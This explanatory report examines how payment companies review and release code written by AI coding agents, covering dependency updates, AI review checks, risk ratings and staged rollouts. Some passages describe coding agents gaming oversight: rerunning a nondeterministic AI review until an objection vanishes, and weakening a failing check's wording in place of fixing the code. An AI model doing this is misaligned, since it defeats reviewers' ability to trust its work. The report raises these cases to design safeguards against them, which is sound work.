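The new code may behave differently. For example, a library that rounds money might start rounding half-cents down, so a 2.5% fee on a $5 sale becomes 12 cents instead of 13. Nothing would crash, and the ledger would still balance. Such changes are common. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites research in which changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Tests often miss them. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, reports that tests reach 58% of a project's direct calls to dependencies, and even a test that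 reaches the rounding function may not include a half-cent amount. The reviewer should therefore do more than glance at the update and should check whether any test would fail if the updated package returned a wrong result.

An agent can also choose a package version with a known vulnerability. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in open-source projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a patched one already existed. The comparison is rough because the agents and people may have had different tasks, and newer models may do better.

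They still make related mistakes. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming tasks that required outside packages, and it declared an outdated version in 29% of runs. They then added a deterministic check that looks up each package in its registry and blocks the edit if the version is outdated or the package does not exist. Agents sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can then register. With the check in place, the agent ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs that had begun with an outdated one. HAL should do better than an agent working from memory because it reads the advisories, but a check like this takes little work to add.

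The most serious danger is that an update brings in malicious code. In October 2026, an attacker released a malicious version of an npm package from Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. It stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the code ran during installation. An agent has to install a package to test it, so the theft would have happened before a reviewer saw the pull request. An isolated machine with no valuable credentials on it, like Stripe's, would limit the damage, but Asher does not say what HAL's machine can reach. The latest version of npm blocks installation scripts unless the user allows them.

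Version pinning, or naming one exact version, prevents a later build from silently fetching a newer release that nobody tested, but it gives no protection if the pinned version is malicious. Provenance checks are meant to help with that by verifying a signed record of which system built a package and from which source code. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release from September 2026 that had a valid record because the attacker had gained access to the project's source code and used its official release process. That malware ran when the program started, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it either.

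Waiting to update would have avoided both releases. Researchers detected the Tensorlake release after about 11 minutes, and the September release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, now waits three days before proposing a routine update, but GitHub exempts security updates so urgent fixes arrive immediately. The Friday job handles the kind of update that skips the wait. A check that always requires the latest release, like the one Sharma and colleagues tested, also conflicts with waiting.

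A reasonable compromise is for the agent to choose the earliest release that fixes the flaw, since it may already be several days old and probably changes less behaviour than later ones. If the only fix is a few hours old, a person should decide whether the flaw or the new release is the bigger risk.

### Complacency and small changes

Asher worries that the more a team trusts HAL, the easier it becomes to approve its pull requests without careful review. Checkout.com tries to prevent this by keeping changes small, believing that people read small changes properly but skim large ones. Reviewers seem to agree, at least about large changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, one respondent no longer reviewed broad generated rewrites in one pass, and 59.5% of respondents wanted safeguards such as a human explanation or a clear human owner before they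 started reviewing.

But keeping changes small may not stop reviewers from becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the typical pull request stayed the same size. In the same repositories, approval rates for human-written changes fell. Some reviewers may have correctly learned which agent work they could trust, and the study doesn't show that small changes get worse reviews than large ones.

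According to Checkout.com figures given by Elgar, the time from opening a pull request to its first review fell by 84% in the year to July, and the time to merge fell by 59%. Clearer tickets and up-to-date branches could explain this, but so could less careful reading. The company could test how carefully reviewers read by occasionally planting a known fault in one of HAL's pull requests, blocking the merge, and recording whether the reviewer spots it.

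Small changes can also combine into a large one that nobody has reviewed as a whole. Imagine that a shop's payment page sends each purchase to a charging service, which creates an idempotency key and contacts a payment provider. The service waits 10 seconds and then reports either a result or a timeout. Two tickets arrive a month apart:

1. The payment page should send the purchase again if it hears nothing for 15 seconds. This is harmless, because the charging service always answers within 10.
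2. The charging service should make up to three attempts of 10 seconds each. HAL correctly uses one key for all three.

The charging service can now take 30 seconds to answer. One day the provider takes 12 seconds to reply. The payment page times out after 15 seconds and sends the purchase again. The charging service treats it as a new purchase and creates a second key, so the customer pays $160 for $80 shoes. Both changes were small and matched their tickets, and both reviewers could reasonably have approved them.

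Only someone who knows both services would be likely to see the problem, and such people may become rarer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners say about review, argues that large volumes of AI-written code make reviews shallower, and that engineers then learn less about the code they share. A team that limits the size of each change therefore also needs to check the combined effect of those changes. For payments, an automatic test could run a whole purchase against a deliberately slow provider and count the charges. The engineer responsible for the payment path could also review each month's changes to it together, as if they were a single pull request.

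## Block: AI reviewers for an agent that can change any service

Checkout.com gives its agent small tasks, but Block, the US company that owns Square and the consumer payment app Cash App, has built one that can change any service in the company. Block relies on a set of AI reviewers, each of which checks a proposed change against one written rule before a person approves the change.

The agent, Builderbot, coordinates several coding agents at once. When Block (2026) announced it in June, it accounted for about 1,500 merged pull requests a week, or 15% of the company's production code changes, which implies a total of roughly 10,000 changes a week. An employee tags Builderbot in Slack with a short task description, or Builderbot picks up a ticket from a team's backlog. It researches the code, plans the change, writes it, opens the pull request and fixes CI failures. Block built it on goose,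 the open-source agent that Stripe also adapted.

Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, later said with the company's second-quarter results that AI agents had helped write and review nearly all production code changes in June, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*. That figure covers all of Block's AI tools, and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting one line to writing a whole feature, so it doesn't show that Builderbot's share has grown. Neither this statement nor the earlier one includes a revert rate or a count of incidents.

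On 10 November 2026 Block launched Builderlab, a platform where other companies' employees and AI agents can work together. Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026) reports that Block expected its first revenue from such products before the end of the year. Block therefore has a commercial reason to describe its internal tools favourably.

### Changing an unfamiliar service

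Builderbot works only on source code and system configuration. Block says the agent does not access or process customer data or payment information. Like the limits on Stripe's devboxes, this restriction protects data but doesn't make the finished code or configuration safe to release.

Builderbot's unusual risk comes from how many services it can change. One of Block's shared repositories contains more than 650 services, according to an early 2026 post by the company. At that time, engineers were giving agents simple, well-understood tickets. In a more ambitious example from the June announcement, a Cash App engineer uses Builderbot to change a Square service they have never worked on. The engineer doesn't have to wait for another team, but may be unable to tell whether the change is right. At Stripe, the engineer who starts a minion reads its code before asking a colleague to review it.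 That first reading is much less useful if the engineer doesn't know the service.

Suppose a Cash App engineer wants to give customers a $5 reward when they spend at least $50 at a Square shop. She asks Builderbot to make Square's payment service notify Cash App when a purchase succeeds, and Builderbot has the service send the notification at authorisation. She tests it with a $60 purchase, and the reward arrives. She doesn't know that the shop can still cancel the payment until capture. A customer can order $60 of goods, cancel, keep the $5 and repeat this the next day. An engineer on the payments team would probably have sent the notification at capture instead.

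Someone who knows the service therefore has to review the change or have already written down what matters. Block requires a person to give final approval, but its descriptions of the system don't say that this person must be on the team that owns the service. Changes to code that moves money should always require approval from someone on that team.

In February 2026, Block announced 4,000 job cuts and described them as a bet on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Buzz, Jack Dorsey's new app to take on Slack* (2026) reports that the plan was to go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Block completed those cuts in the second quarter, and Observer mentions reports of a second round in November. The figures cover all staff, not just engineers, and they don't show whether code review has become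 better or worse. But the cuts matter to any safeguard that depends on finding someone who knows an old service, since that person may have left.

### From one command to one report

Joah Gerstenberg described the review system in April 2026 in Block's *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence*. The system's first checks are ordinary code. Block was giving all its repositories the same short commands for formatting and testing, so that an agent could run the checks even in an unfamiliar repository. Small scripts run these commands automatically before the agent uploads its work, which should catch many faults that previously would not have appeared until CI.

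The AI review also starts with a single command, `sq agents review`. Block installs it on every engineer's computer and every cloud machine that runs agents, so a person working on a laptop and an agent working overnight get the same review. In the reward example, the review would go like this:

1. Builderbot finishes the change to Square's payment service and runs the command.
2. The command collects the checks that apply to the changed code. A check is a text file of instructions for a reviewing agent, which the owners of a module (one part of the codebase) keep in that module's directory. Block's examples are a check on card-data compliance in the payments directory and a security check in the directory for logins.
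3. The command adds global checks, which cover concerns shared across the company, such as standards for the interfaces between services.
4. A separate reviewing agent runs each check. All of them work at the same time, and each has its own context window, so the agent that looks for exposed card numbers doesn't also have to read the rules on interfaces.
5. The command combines their findings into one report.
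6. A person reads the change and decides whether to approve it.

The payments team could have written a check that forbids paying out money before capture, because shops can cancel a payment until then. The reviewing agent would have had a good chance of noticing that the new reward breaks this rule. The Cash App engineer would not have needed to know about the rule, because it belongs to the code and applies to anyone who changes it. A similar check could require every retry of a charge to use the same idempotency key, which would address the faulty retry loop.

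Stripe also attaches written rules to directories, but its rule files guide the agent that writes the code. Block has such files too, but it keeps its review checks separate because every line in a general instruction file takes up space in the context of every agent that works there. Block says this has worked much better than a single prompt for a whole system, though it gives no figures. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, does something similar. It turned its engineering standards into short structured statements, and its AI reviewer loads a full document only when it needs more detail.

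When many agents share the review, their false alarms add up. Suppose 20 checks apply to a change, and each one wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes. If the errors are independent, a sound change has a 64% chance of getting at least one false objection. Engineers who see an objection on most pull requests will soon learn to ignore the objections. A company should therefore measure each check's false alarms and remove or rewrite the checks that raise the most.

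An AI review can also give different answers about the same code. Suppose a reviewing agent notices a fault in 80% of runs. A coding agent that can run the review repeatedly might make irrelevant edits and try again until the objection disappears. Within five attempts, it has a 67% chance of getting a clean report with the fault still there. An objection should stay on the record until somebody resolves it, even if a later run doesn't repeat it.

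The checks also need protection, because they are text files in the codebase and Block says Builderbot can contribute to any code in the company. An agent that fails a check might loosen the check's wording instead of correcting its code. Block doesn't describe a safeguard against this. A simple one would be to run the checks from the shared code, not from the agent's proposed change, and to let only a module's owners approve edits to them.

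Block expects people to give the final approval rather than do the initial analysis. This saves time, but whether AI review can replace a human reading is disputed. A clean report on the reward would mean very little if the payments directory had no rule about cancelled purchases.

### How an incident becomes a check

Owners won't think of every rule in advance, so Block has agents that regularly read incident records, announcements and messages, and propose new checks. A proposed check can apply to one module with a recurring problem or to the whole company. It can be deterministic or a written instruction for a reviewing agent. People review each proposal before it takes effect.

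If the reward went live and Block's staff found accounts with dozens of rewards for cancelled orders, an engineer would write up the incident and an agent would read the report. The agent could propose the written rule about waiting for capture, or an automatic test that authorises a $60 purchase, cancels it and fails if Cash App pays out $5.

The test is better protection against the same fault because it is deterministic, but it covers only this reward. The written rule could catch a similar fault in a future loyalty scheme that no existing test covers. After a costly incident, a payment company should usually add both.

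This is a sensible way to use incident reports, which companies often file and then ignore. However, it can only prevent repeat incidents, and in payments the first may already have cost customers money. A badly worded rule could also block good changes for years. Before accepting a proposed check, engineers could run it on the change that caused the incident and a few hundred past changes that caused no trouble. If it misses the faulty change or flags many of the harmless ones, it isn't ready. Block has not said how many proposals its engineers accept, or whether accepted checks have stopped any incidents from recurring.

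### Repairing faults that appear only sometimes

A test that fails before a fix and passes afterwards is normally good evidence that the fix worked, but it is much weaker evidence when the fault appears in only some runs. Moneybot, Cash App's AI financial assistant, has many such faults because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Block's *Autohealing Moneybot*, published in August 2026, describes a system of six agents that repairs them. The system corrects the assistant's answers, not the code that moves money, but the same statistics apply to any intermittent fault.

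In one case, a customer asked about wire transfers and then whether their account was personal or business. Moneybot replied that the account was personal without looking it up. The answer sounded plausible, and another time Moneybot might have checked or said it didn't know.

To start the repair, an agent reads the failed conversation and writes a test that imitates it without customer data. The agent runs the test ten times on a test account. A second language model judges the answers, because a simple text comparison couldn't recognise every acceptable wording. If the fault appears only once, the agent extends the sample to 20 runs. If it never appears, the system stops and leaves the ticket for a person, because it can't verify a fix without first reproducing the fault.

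While these tests run, another agent works out what went wrong. It may only suggest fixes that use abilities Moneybot already has. A fixing agent then makes the change. In this case, it added an instruction never to state a fact about a customer's account unless the fact came from a lookup or the account's context. A verifying agent repeats the test on the changed version with the same number of runs. If the results are consistently good and much better than the baseline, the system opens one pull request for the fix and another to add the test permanently, and people decide whether to merge them.

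Block reports more than 40 verified fixes. It also says over 100 reported failures no longer reproduce because the assistant has since improved.

To see how much a clean set of runs proves, suppose a fault appears in 20% of runs and the attempted fix does nothing. Each run still has an 80% chance of looking fine. The chance that ten in a row look fine is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For 14 runs it is 0.8^14, or about 4%. Rarer faults need far more runs:

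| Fault appears in | Chance that ten runs miss it | Clean runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% of runs | 11% | 14 |
| 5% of runs | 60% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 299 |

A fault that appears in 20% of runs will usually show up at least twice in Block's first ten, so the system will usually use only ten runs to verify the fix too. That leaves the 11% risk. Block keeps the samples small because each run is a full conversation, which is expensive.

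Ten runs are also weak evidence that a fault is gone. More often than not, they would miss a fault that appears in 5% of conversations. If Block relied on samples of that size for the 100 failures that no longer reproduce, some of those failures may still be affecting customers.

The 4% for 14 runs is the chance that a fix that doesn't work will still pass. The share of passing fixes that don't work also depends on how many of the proposed fixes are good. Suppose agents propose 1,000 fixes for faults of this kind and only 100 work. Those 100 pass, but so do about 40 of the other 900, so more than a quarter of the fixes that pass don't work. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each bad fix gets another chance to pass by luck. Block limits the number of attempts but doesn't publish the limit.

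Sampling is impractical for the rarest payment faults. If a bug charged one customer in 10,000 twice, engineers would need about 30,000 clean runs to get below the same 5%. With ordinary code, they can often do better by making the fault happen every time.

For example, two employees of a shop might refund the same $80 purchase at the same moment. Each request checks whether the purchase has already been refunded, finds that it hasn't, and issues a refund, so the customer gets $160. This happens only if the second request arrives in the few milliseconds between the first request's check and its record of the refund. A test can pause the first request between those two steps and then send the second. The fault then appears in every run, so one failure before the fix and one pass afterwards are strong evidence that the fix works. Similarly, when a fault in Moneybot depends on a changing balance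 or an expiring offer, Block holds those values constant in the test.

### Several people steering one agent

Block promotes the ability of several people to direct Builderbot in one Slack thread while it works, but this makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose Builderbot had first correctly placed the reward notification at capture, and an engineer named Daniel had then written in the thread that customers should get the reward immediately. Builderbot moves the notification to authorisation, and Daniel approves the pull request. The record lists Builderbot as the author and Daniel as the reviewer, although his comment caused the fault.

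Hyrax's *Builderbot Breaks the Audit Trail* (2026), a post on a small company's blog the day after Block's announcement, argues that failures like this are built into the design because the conversation is the specification. The objection is a good one, because a ticket gives reviewers one text to compare the code with, while a thread may contain suggestions, changes of mind and jokes. People can also edit or delete Slack messages later.

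A payment company could keep the thread and still fix most of these problems. Before writing any code, the agent would summarise the agreed request, and one named person would confirm the summary. The company would store it with the pull request, along with a copy of the thread. Checkout.com's rule that requesters cannot approve would apply to everyone who steered the agent. If the whole payments team joined the thread, the change would need a reviewer from outside the team, so it would be wise for one member to stay out.

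The Moneybot repair system already has part of this protection. Its agents can act on comments from automated reviewers, but they can only reply to comments from people. A person has to direct any code change that results from a human comment.

By early 2026, Block also had rules for naming AI tools as co-authors of the changes they helped write, and it encouraged teams to label pull requests with a significant AI contribution. This doesn't settle whose access rights a shared agent should use. An engineer who helped build the company's first agent for Slack recalls in Block's *Buzz!* that the team asked colleagues this question and "everyone volunteered someone else." The usual practice is to give an agent a person's credentials, but then the agent's actions look the same as that person's in the logs.

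Block released Buzz, an open-source workspace, in July 2026 and later used it as the basis for Builderlab. Buzz gives every agent its own cryptographic key. The agent's owner signs a narrow authorisation of what the agent may do, and the agent signs its own work, so the records show both who did the work and who allowed it. If someone steals an agent's key, the company can revoke that agent's access without replacing the owner's identity. If the owner leaves, the agent can no longer reconnect.

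The project's documentation, *Buzz*, describes one log that holds every message, review approval and code event, each signed by the person or agent responsible. The log is a hash chain: each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) reports that Block presented agents at the launch as named and auditable members of a team.

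This is much better than borrowed credentials, and an investigator could use the log to find Daniel's comment within minutes. But signatures record who said what, and they neither show whose words led the agent to write a particular line nor stop Daniel from approving the change. Stopping him requires an approval gate, a step at which an automated workflow waits for the right person. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Buzz's workflow gates were unfinished at the July launch, and the documentation still listed them as unfinished in August. Block has also described these controls for Buzz, whereas its June announcement described Builderbot working in Slack.

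For payment software, the approver should also sign the exact version of the code they reviewed. In one story in the Buzz documentation, an agent drafts release notes, receives a thumbs-up from a person and ships the release. The signature on that thumbs-up proves who clicked, but not whether they had looked at the code.

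## Adyen: rating the risk of each change and releasing it in stages

Adyen is testing a system that uses AI to rate the risk of each code change, to help reviewers with many pull requests waiting decide which ones to read carefully. It is also expanding the controls that apply after approval, when a change starts to handle real payments.

Tom Adams, Adyen's chief technology officer, described how the company rates the risk of each change and releases it in stages in *AI in our development lifecycle* (2026). Adyen has about 1,400 developers and 57 million lines of code, and it processed more than €1.5 trillion of payments in the previous year. Nearly all its engineers use AI. Merge requests (Adyen's name for pull requests) per developer have risen by 48%, while developers estimate that AI saves them 15% of their time. Some of the extra merge requests may therefore be smaller changes, or work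 nobody would have bothered with before.

If the number of developers stays the same, someone who used to review ten merge requests a week now has almost fifteen. Adams reports that reviews take longer and that reviewers raise more objections in each one, though he gives no figures. The objections could mean that the code has become worse or that reviewers are checking it carefully. At Checkout.com the wait for a first review fell by 84% in a year, but it isn't clear which company's trend is more concerning.

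### Low, mid, high or unknown

In Adyen's pilot, an AI model tags every merge request as low, mid, high or unknown risk. The rating depends on how likely a fault is, whether the change affects critical payment flows or security, whether it alters the software's behaviour, how easily engineers could reverse it and how safely they could release it. Individual repositories can have additional criteria. The tag informs the author and the reviewer, and Adams does not mention any change to who must approve a merge request.

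He justifies the tags by arguing that reviewers' effort often doesn't match the risk. A small change might correct a typo or open a security hole.

A line of code that gets a currency's decimal places wrong can make a payment 100 times too large or too small. Shops send Adyen most amounts as whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, so £10 becomes 1000, but ¥10 stays 10 because the yen has no decimals. Adyen's *Currency codes* lists the decimals for each currency and departs from the international standard for four of them. For example, Adyen uses two decimals for the Chilean peso, where the standard has none, and no decimals for the Indonesian rupiah, where the standard has two.

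A coding agent might notice the mismatch and "correct" the peso from 2 decimal places to 0. A shop selling something for 10,400 pesos, about $10.50, would still send 1040000, as Adyen's documentation requires. Adyen's software would now read this as 1,040,000 pesos instead of 10,400.00, and the customer would pay more than $1,000. If the agent also "corrected" the rupiah from 0 decimal places to 2, a sale of 100,000 rupiah would become one of 1,000, and the shop would receive a hundredth of the price.

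Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, had this problem as a merchant using Adyen. Its donation software treated the peso as having no decimals and sent a gift of 10,400 pesos as 10400, so Adyen charged the donor 104 pesos, or about ten cents. The fix added 56 lines and removed 8. A reviewer who judges risk by the size of a change would read that fix far more carefully than the one-character change that could cause a similar fault for every shop.

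Adyen's criteria should rate the risk more accurately. A description such as "match the international standard" makes a fault seem unlikely, but the change alters what customers pay, and undoing it would mean refunding them one by one.

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested how well the size of a code change predicts its risk at Amazon's Prime Video, using 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. A statistical model that used only measures of size, such as the number of lines and files changed, found 61% of the risky changes, and nearly half its warnings were false. When the model instead used measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, it found 78%, and 15% of its warnings were false. Even structural measures would not help with the currency table, which is about as simple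 as code gets, so a useful rating has to take account of what the number in the table means.

### When the rating is wrong

Tagging a safe change as high risk wastes some of a reviewer's time, but tagging a risky change as low risk is more dangerous, because the reviewer may read it less carefully than if it had no tag.

Kurup and colleagues also tried something close to Adyen's method. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change with its description, some business context and a few labelled examples. It flagged 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Across the whole set, that means about 33 missed changes and more than 600 false alarms. The model is over a year old, and current models should do better.

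Meta has trained models specifically to rate the risk of code changes. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, calculated that with the best model, holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have prevented about 42% of severe incidents, and holding back half would have prevented 89%. Meta's engineers have since developed the score further. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. That is a strong result, but 40% of the harmful changes would still get no warning.

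Whether such a rating helps depends on how reviewers respond to it. Assume that reviewers catch 60% of dangerous changes when there are no tags. Once tags appear, they catch 80% of the dangerous changes tagged high but, because they relax, only 30% of those tagged low. If the model tags 60% of the dangerous changes high, reviewers catch:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

The tags have achieved nothing. If the model tags only 42% of them as high-risk, reviewers catch 51%, and the company would have been safer without the tags. The reviewers' percentages are invented, but Adyen could measure the real ones.

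The evidence is better for changes with a high rating. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 of the riskiest changes. For about half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without a suitable expert's approval. Reviewers wrote 9% more long comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, while the time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45%. The trial did not measure incidents or cover changes with lower scores, which reviewers might check less carefully.

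A deterministic check could prevent the worst mistakes by setting a minimum rating. Any change to the currency table, the ledger or the fee calculation would count as high risk, whatever rating the model gave it. Abreu and colleagues explain that Meta once used lists of risky files to decide which changes to freeze, but found them imprecise because even adding a comment to a listed file would count as risky. For the few files that determine how much people pay, some unnecessary reviews are acceptable. Meta's system for approving changes without a human reviewer still has a rule of this kind, which excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

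Reviewers should also treat "unknown" as high. A busy person could easily take it to mean that the model found nothing wrong.

Adyen has not published how often its tags are right. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes one way to measure this in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. For about three weeks, its engineers adjusted the rating prompt while the ratings had no effect on anyone's work. They then showed each rating with its reasons and an "Incorrect?" button before letting low-risk changes skip human review. The button is useful, but people have little reason to report a low rating that saves them work, so Adyen should also have an expert thoroughly review a random sample of low-rated changes.

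### Mapping the blast radius

Nobody can tell from one changed line how many programs use the currency table. Adyen built a system called Architect to answer such questions, and Jones, Hommos and Stump (2026), in *We built Architect for humans. Agents made it transformative*, describe the three maps it combines:

- The code map records which parts of Adyen's main Java codebase use which others. It covers about 250,000 classes, the basic units of a Java program, in more than 6,000 modules. When the shared code changes, a program rebuilds only the changed files and updates the map.
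- The service map shows which running programs call one another. It covers about 3,000 services and 470,000 connections, and Adyen builds it from traces, the records that programs produce as they handle requests. At peak there are 7 million of these records a second.
- The infrastructure map places each machine in its rack, floor and data centre. Adyen refreshes it a couple of times a day.

An engineer estimates the blast radius of a change by starting with the changed class and following the links outwards. For the currency table, the code map would list every class that reads it, directly or through another class. The service map would show which other services call the programs containing those classes, and the infrastructure map would show where those programs and services run. An agent can trace these links with a read-only query that combines the maps. With the maps, an agent can work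 out what depends on a failing service in a few seconds, a task that once took Adyen's engineers about 45 minutes.

This is much better than asking a model to guess from the source code, but the maps can still understate the damage a change could do. Traces show only calls that have happened. Knight Capital had not used its Power Peg function for nine years, so a service map would not have shown it, although a code map would have. Adyen's maps also leave out the software that depends most on the currency table, because that software belongs to Adyen's customers. Shops have written their own programs to match the table's decimals.

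Tom Adams does not say whether the risk tags use Architect. They should, because the number of affected services would give the model a fact to work from.

### Splitting 2,000 jobs into 40 packages

Adyen has also used AI to limit how much a future change can break. About 2,000 background jobs handle captures, reconciliation and reports for more than 40 card networks. All the jobs ran from one deployment image, a package containing programs and everything they need to run. A bad update to the image could therefore affect every network.

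A couple of engineers working with AI split it into more than 40 images, one for each scheme, in two months and without causing any incidents. Adams estimates that the work would normally have taken several teams 6 to 12 months, with a substantial risk of leaving something out. A faulty update to one scheme's image should now affect only that scheme, whether a person or AI wrote it.

This is good evidence that skilled engineers can use AI to speed up a large change to critical payment software, but weaker evidence about safety. Even if each of the 40 new images had a 5% chance of causing an incident, there would be a 13% chance of no incidents (0.95^40). Some jobs may also run only quarterly or yearly, so a missing file could cause problems later.

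The task also suited AI. The engineers wanted the jobs to behave exactly as before, and a missing component usually crashes a program, so it is easier to notice than a wrong fee, which leaves the program running. Adams chose this example from the company's successes and gives no incident rate for AI-assisted changes in general.

### Why error codes are not enough

When a web server answers a request, it includes a status code, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal fault. A rise in 500s strongly suggests that a release has broken something. But a server that charges 1,040,000 pesos instead of 10,400 returns 200, because it handled the request without a technical fault. If a server sends a bank badly formatted data and the bank declines the card, the server may also return 200, since a refusal is a valid answer.

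Adyen therefore watches business measures as well. Adams names four of them, and the faults and timings below are illustrations:

| Measure | A fault that would change it | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion, the share of attempted payments that succeed | Bad data makes one bank decline good cards | Minutes to hours |
| Fraud rate | New code skips a fraud check | Days to weeks, as cardholders report payments |
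| Payout timing | A job misses a bank's daily deadline | About a day |
| Balance correctness | The software deducts a fee twice | When a check runs on the balance |

Engineers have to consider these measures together. If a release skips a fraud check, conversion rises immediately because fewer payments fail, but the company doesn't discover the stolen cards until weeks later. A company that looked only at conversion would mistake the faulty release for an improvement and roll it out further.

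The mistaken currency correction would also affect payment success rates differently in each currency. Many banks would refuse peso payments that were a hundred times too large, so the share of peso payments that succeed would fall. The rupiah payments would be a hundred times too small, and banks would approve them. An alarm on the average payment amount in each currency would catch both errors.

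### How many payments it takes to see a fault

Adyen has long separated installing code from switching it on. Toneman (2018), in *From 0 — $100 billion*, explains that Adyen's engineers turn on new features one at a time in production and then canary them, the first step of a staged rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that canarying is needed because tests don't cover everything and test environments differ from production, so some defects will get through. Turning on one feature at a time also makes it easier to find the cause when a measurement changes.

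The difficulty is knowing when normal measurements mean that the release is safe. Say that banks normally approve 90% of payments, and a fault lowers this to 89.5%. At Adyen's volume, half a percentage point would be worth more than €20 million of sales a day. To look for the fall, the company sends some payments through the new version and compares them with an equal number handled by the old one. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule for the number of payments needed in each group:

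n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much individual results vary. For an outcome that is either yes or no, the variance is the approval rate times the refusal rate, so:

n ≈ 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.005² = 57,600

The factor of 16 assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, so even with 57,600 payments in each group, the company would miss one such fault in five.

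Adyen was processing hundreds of payments a second in 2021, according to *Design to Duty* (Pino, 2021). At 500 a second, with 1% going to the new version, the test would take a little over three hours. But Adyen supports thousands of combinations of payment and payout methods, and a fault may affect only one. For a payment method used in one payment out of 1,000, the same test would take 133 days. Adyen could shorten it by sending more of those payments to the new version or by settling for detecting larger faults. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes only about 600 payments in each group.

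A test stopped after 5,000 payments in each group would detect the half-point fall only about 13% of the time, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that no such fall had occurred. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes that the team decide in advance the smallest fall it wants to detect, and complete the release only when there is enough data to detect a fall of that size.

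Checking too often causes the opposite problem. The 5% false-alarm rate assumes that somebody looks at the result once, at the end. If a program checks every minute and stops the release at the first bad result, it will stop many good releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes tests developed at Netflix that limit false alarms during continuous monitoring. With these tests, a company can stop a very bad release early without rejecting too many good ones.

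### Errors too rare for a rollout to reveal

Better statistics help little in detecting an error that affects one payment in 100,000. By the same calculation as for Moneybot's intermittent faults, such an error has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 300,000 payments. A canary that handles 1% of 500 payments a second would need almost 17 hours to process that many.

Even then, the error has probably happened once, but people may not have noticed it. If it makes the payment fail, the approval rate falls from 90% to 89.999%. By the same rule as before, detecting that fall would take 14.4 billion payments in each group, or nearly two years of all the traffic. After a full release, the error would affect about 430 payments a day.

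Catching errors this rare requires checking every payment, using ledger invariants and reconciliation. Adyen checks one invariant before a change is released. Pino explains that new entries can reach Adyen's ledger only through templates, which turn amounts and accounts into ledger lines. Whenever someone changes a template, a program replaces the amounts with symbols and proves that the lines add up to zero for every possible combination.

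For example, a template for a sale S with a fee F might create lines of S, −(S − F) and −F, which always add up to zero. If an agent removes the fee line, the remaining lines add up to F and the proof fails. The proof covers every amount, so it exposes the fault however rarely customers would have triggered it.

A ledger template can balance and still record something that never happened. For example, a bug could leave one captured payment in 100,000, or 430 a day, out of the file that Adyen sends to a card scheme. If one of these were an $80 sale, conversion would look normal because the bank approved the purchase, and the ledger entries would balance, but the scheme would never collect the $80. Adyen would find all 430, however small their share of the total, because it matches its partners' reports to individual transactions and these payments would have no matching line.

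The reports may take days to arrive, while a rollout can reach every customer within hours. For changes to captures, fees or payouts, a company should therefore limit the release to a small share of traffic until the first reports arrive. In this example, waiting two days at 1% would leave about nine missing payments to trace, compared with more than 860 after a full release.

Reconciliation would still miss the faulty retry loop's double charge. To catch that, a payment company could look for the same card paying the same shop the same amount twice within a few minutes, but it would have to accept that some of those customers meant to buy twice.

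## What coding agents get wrong in tests on payment code and long-lived software

None of the four payment companies publishes how often its agents' changes are wrong. Controlled tests, in which researchers give agents set tasks and grade the results, provide some evidence. Stripe published the most relevant one in November 2026.

The test covers the code that businesses write to connect to Stripe, not Stripe's own core, so its scores don't measure how often minions fail. But it shows how well current agents handle payment logic when somebody checks the details.

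### Stripe's 69 integration tasks

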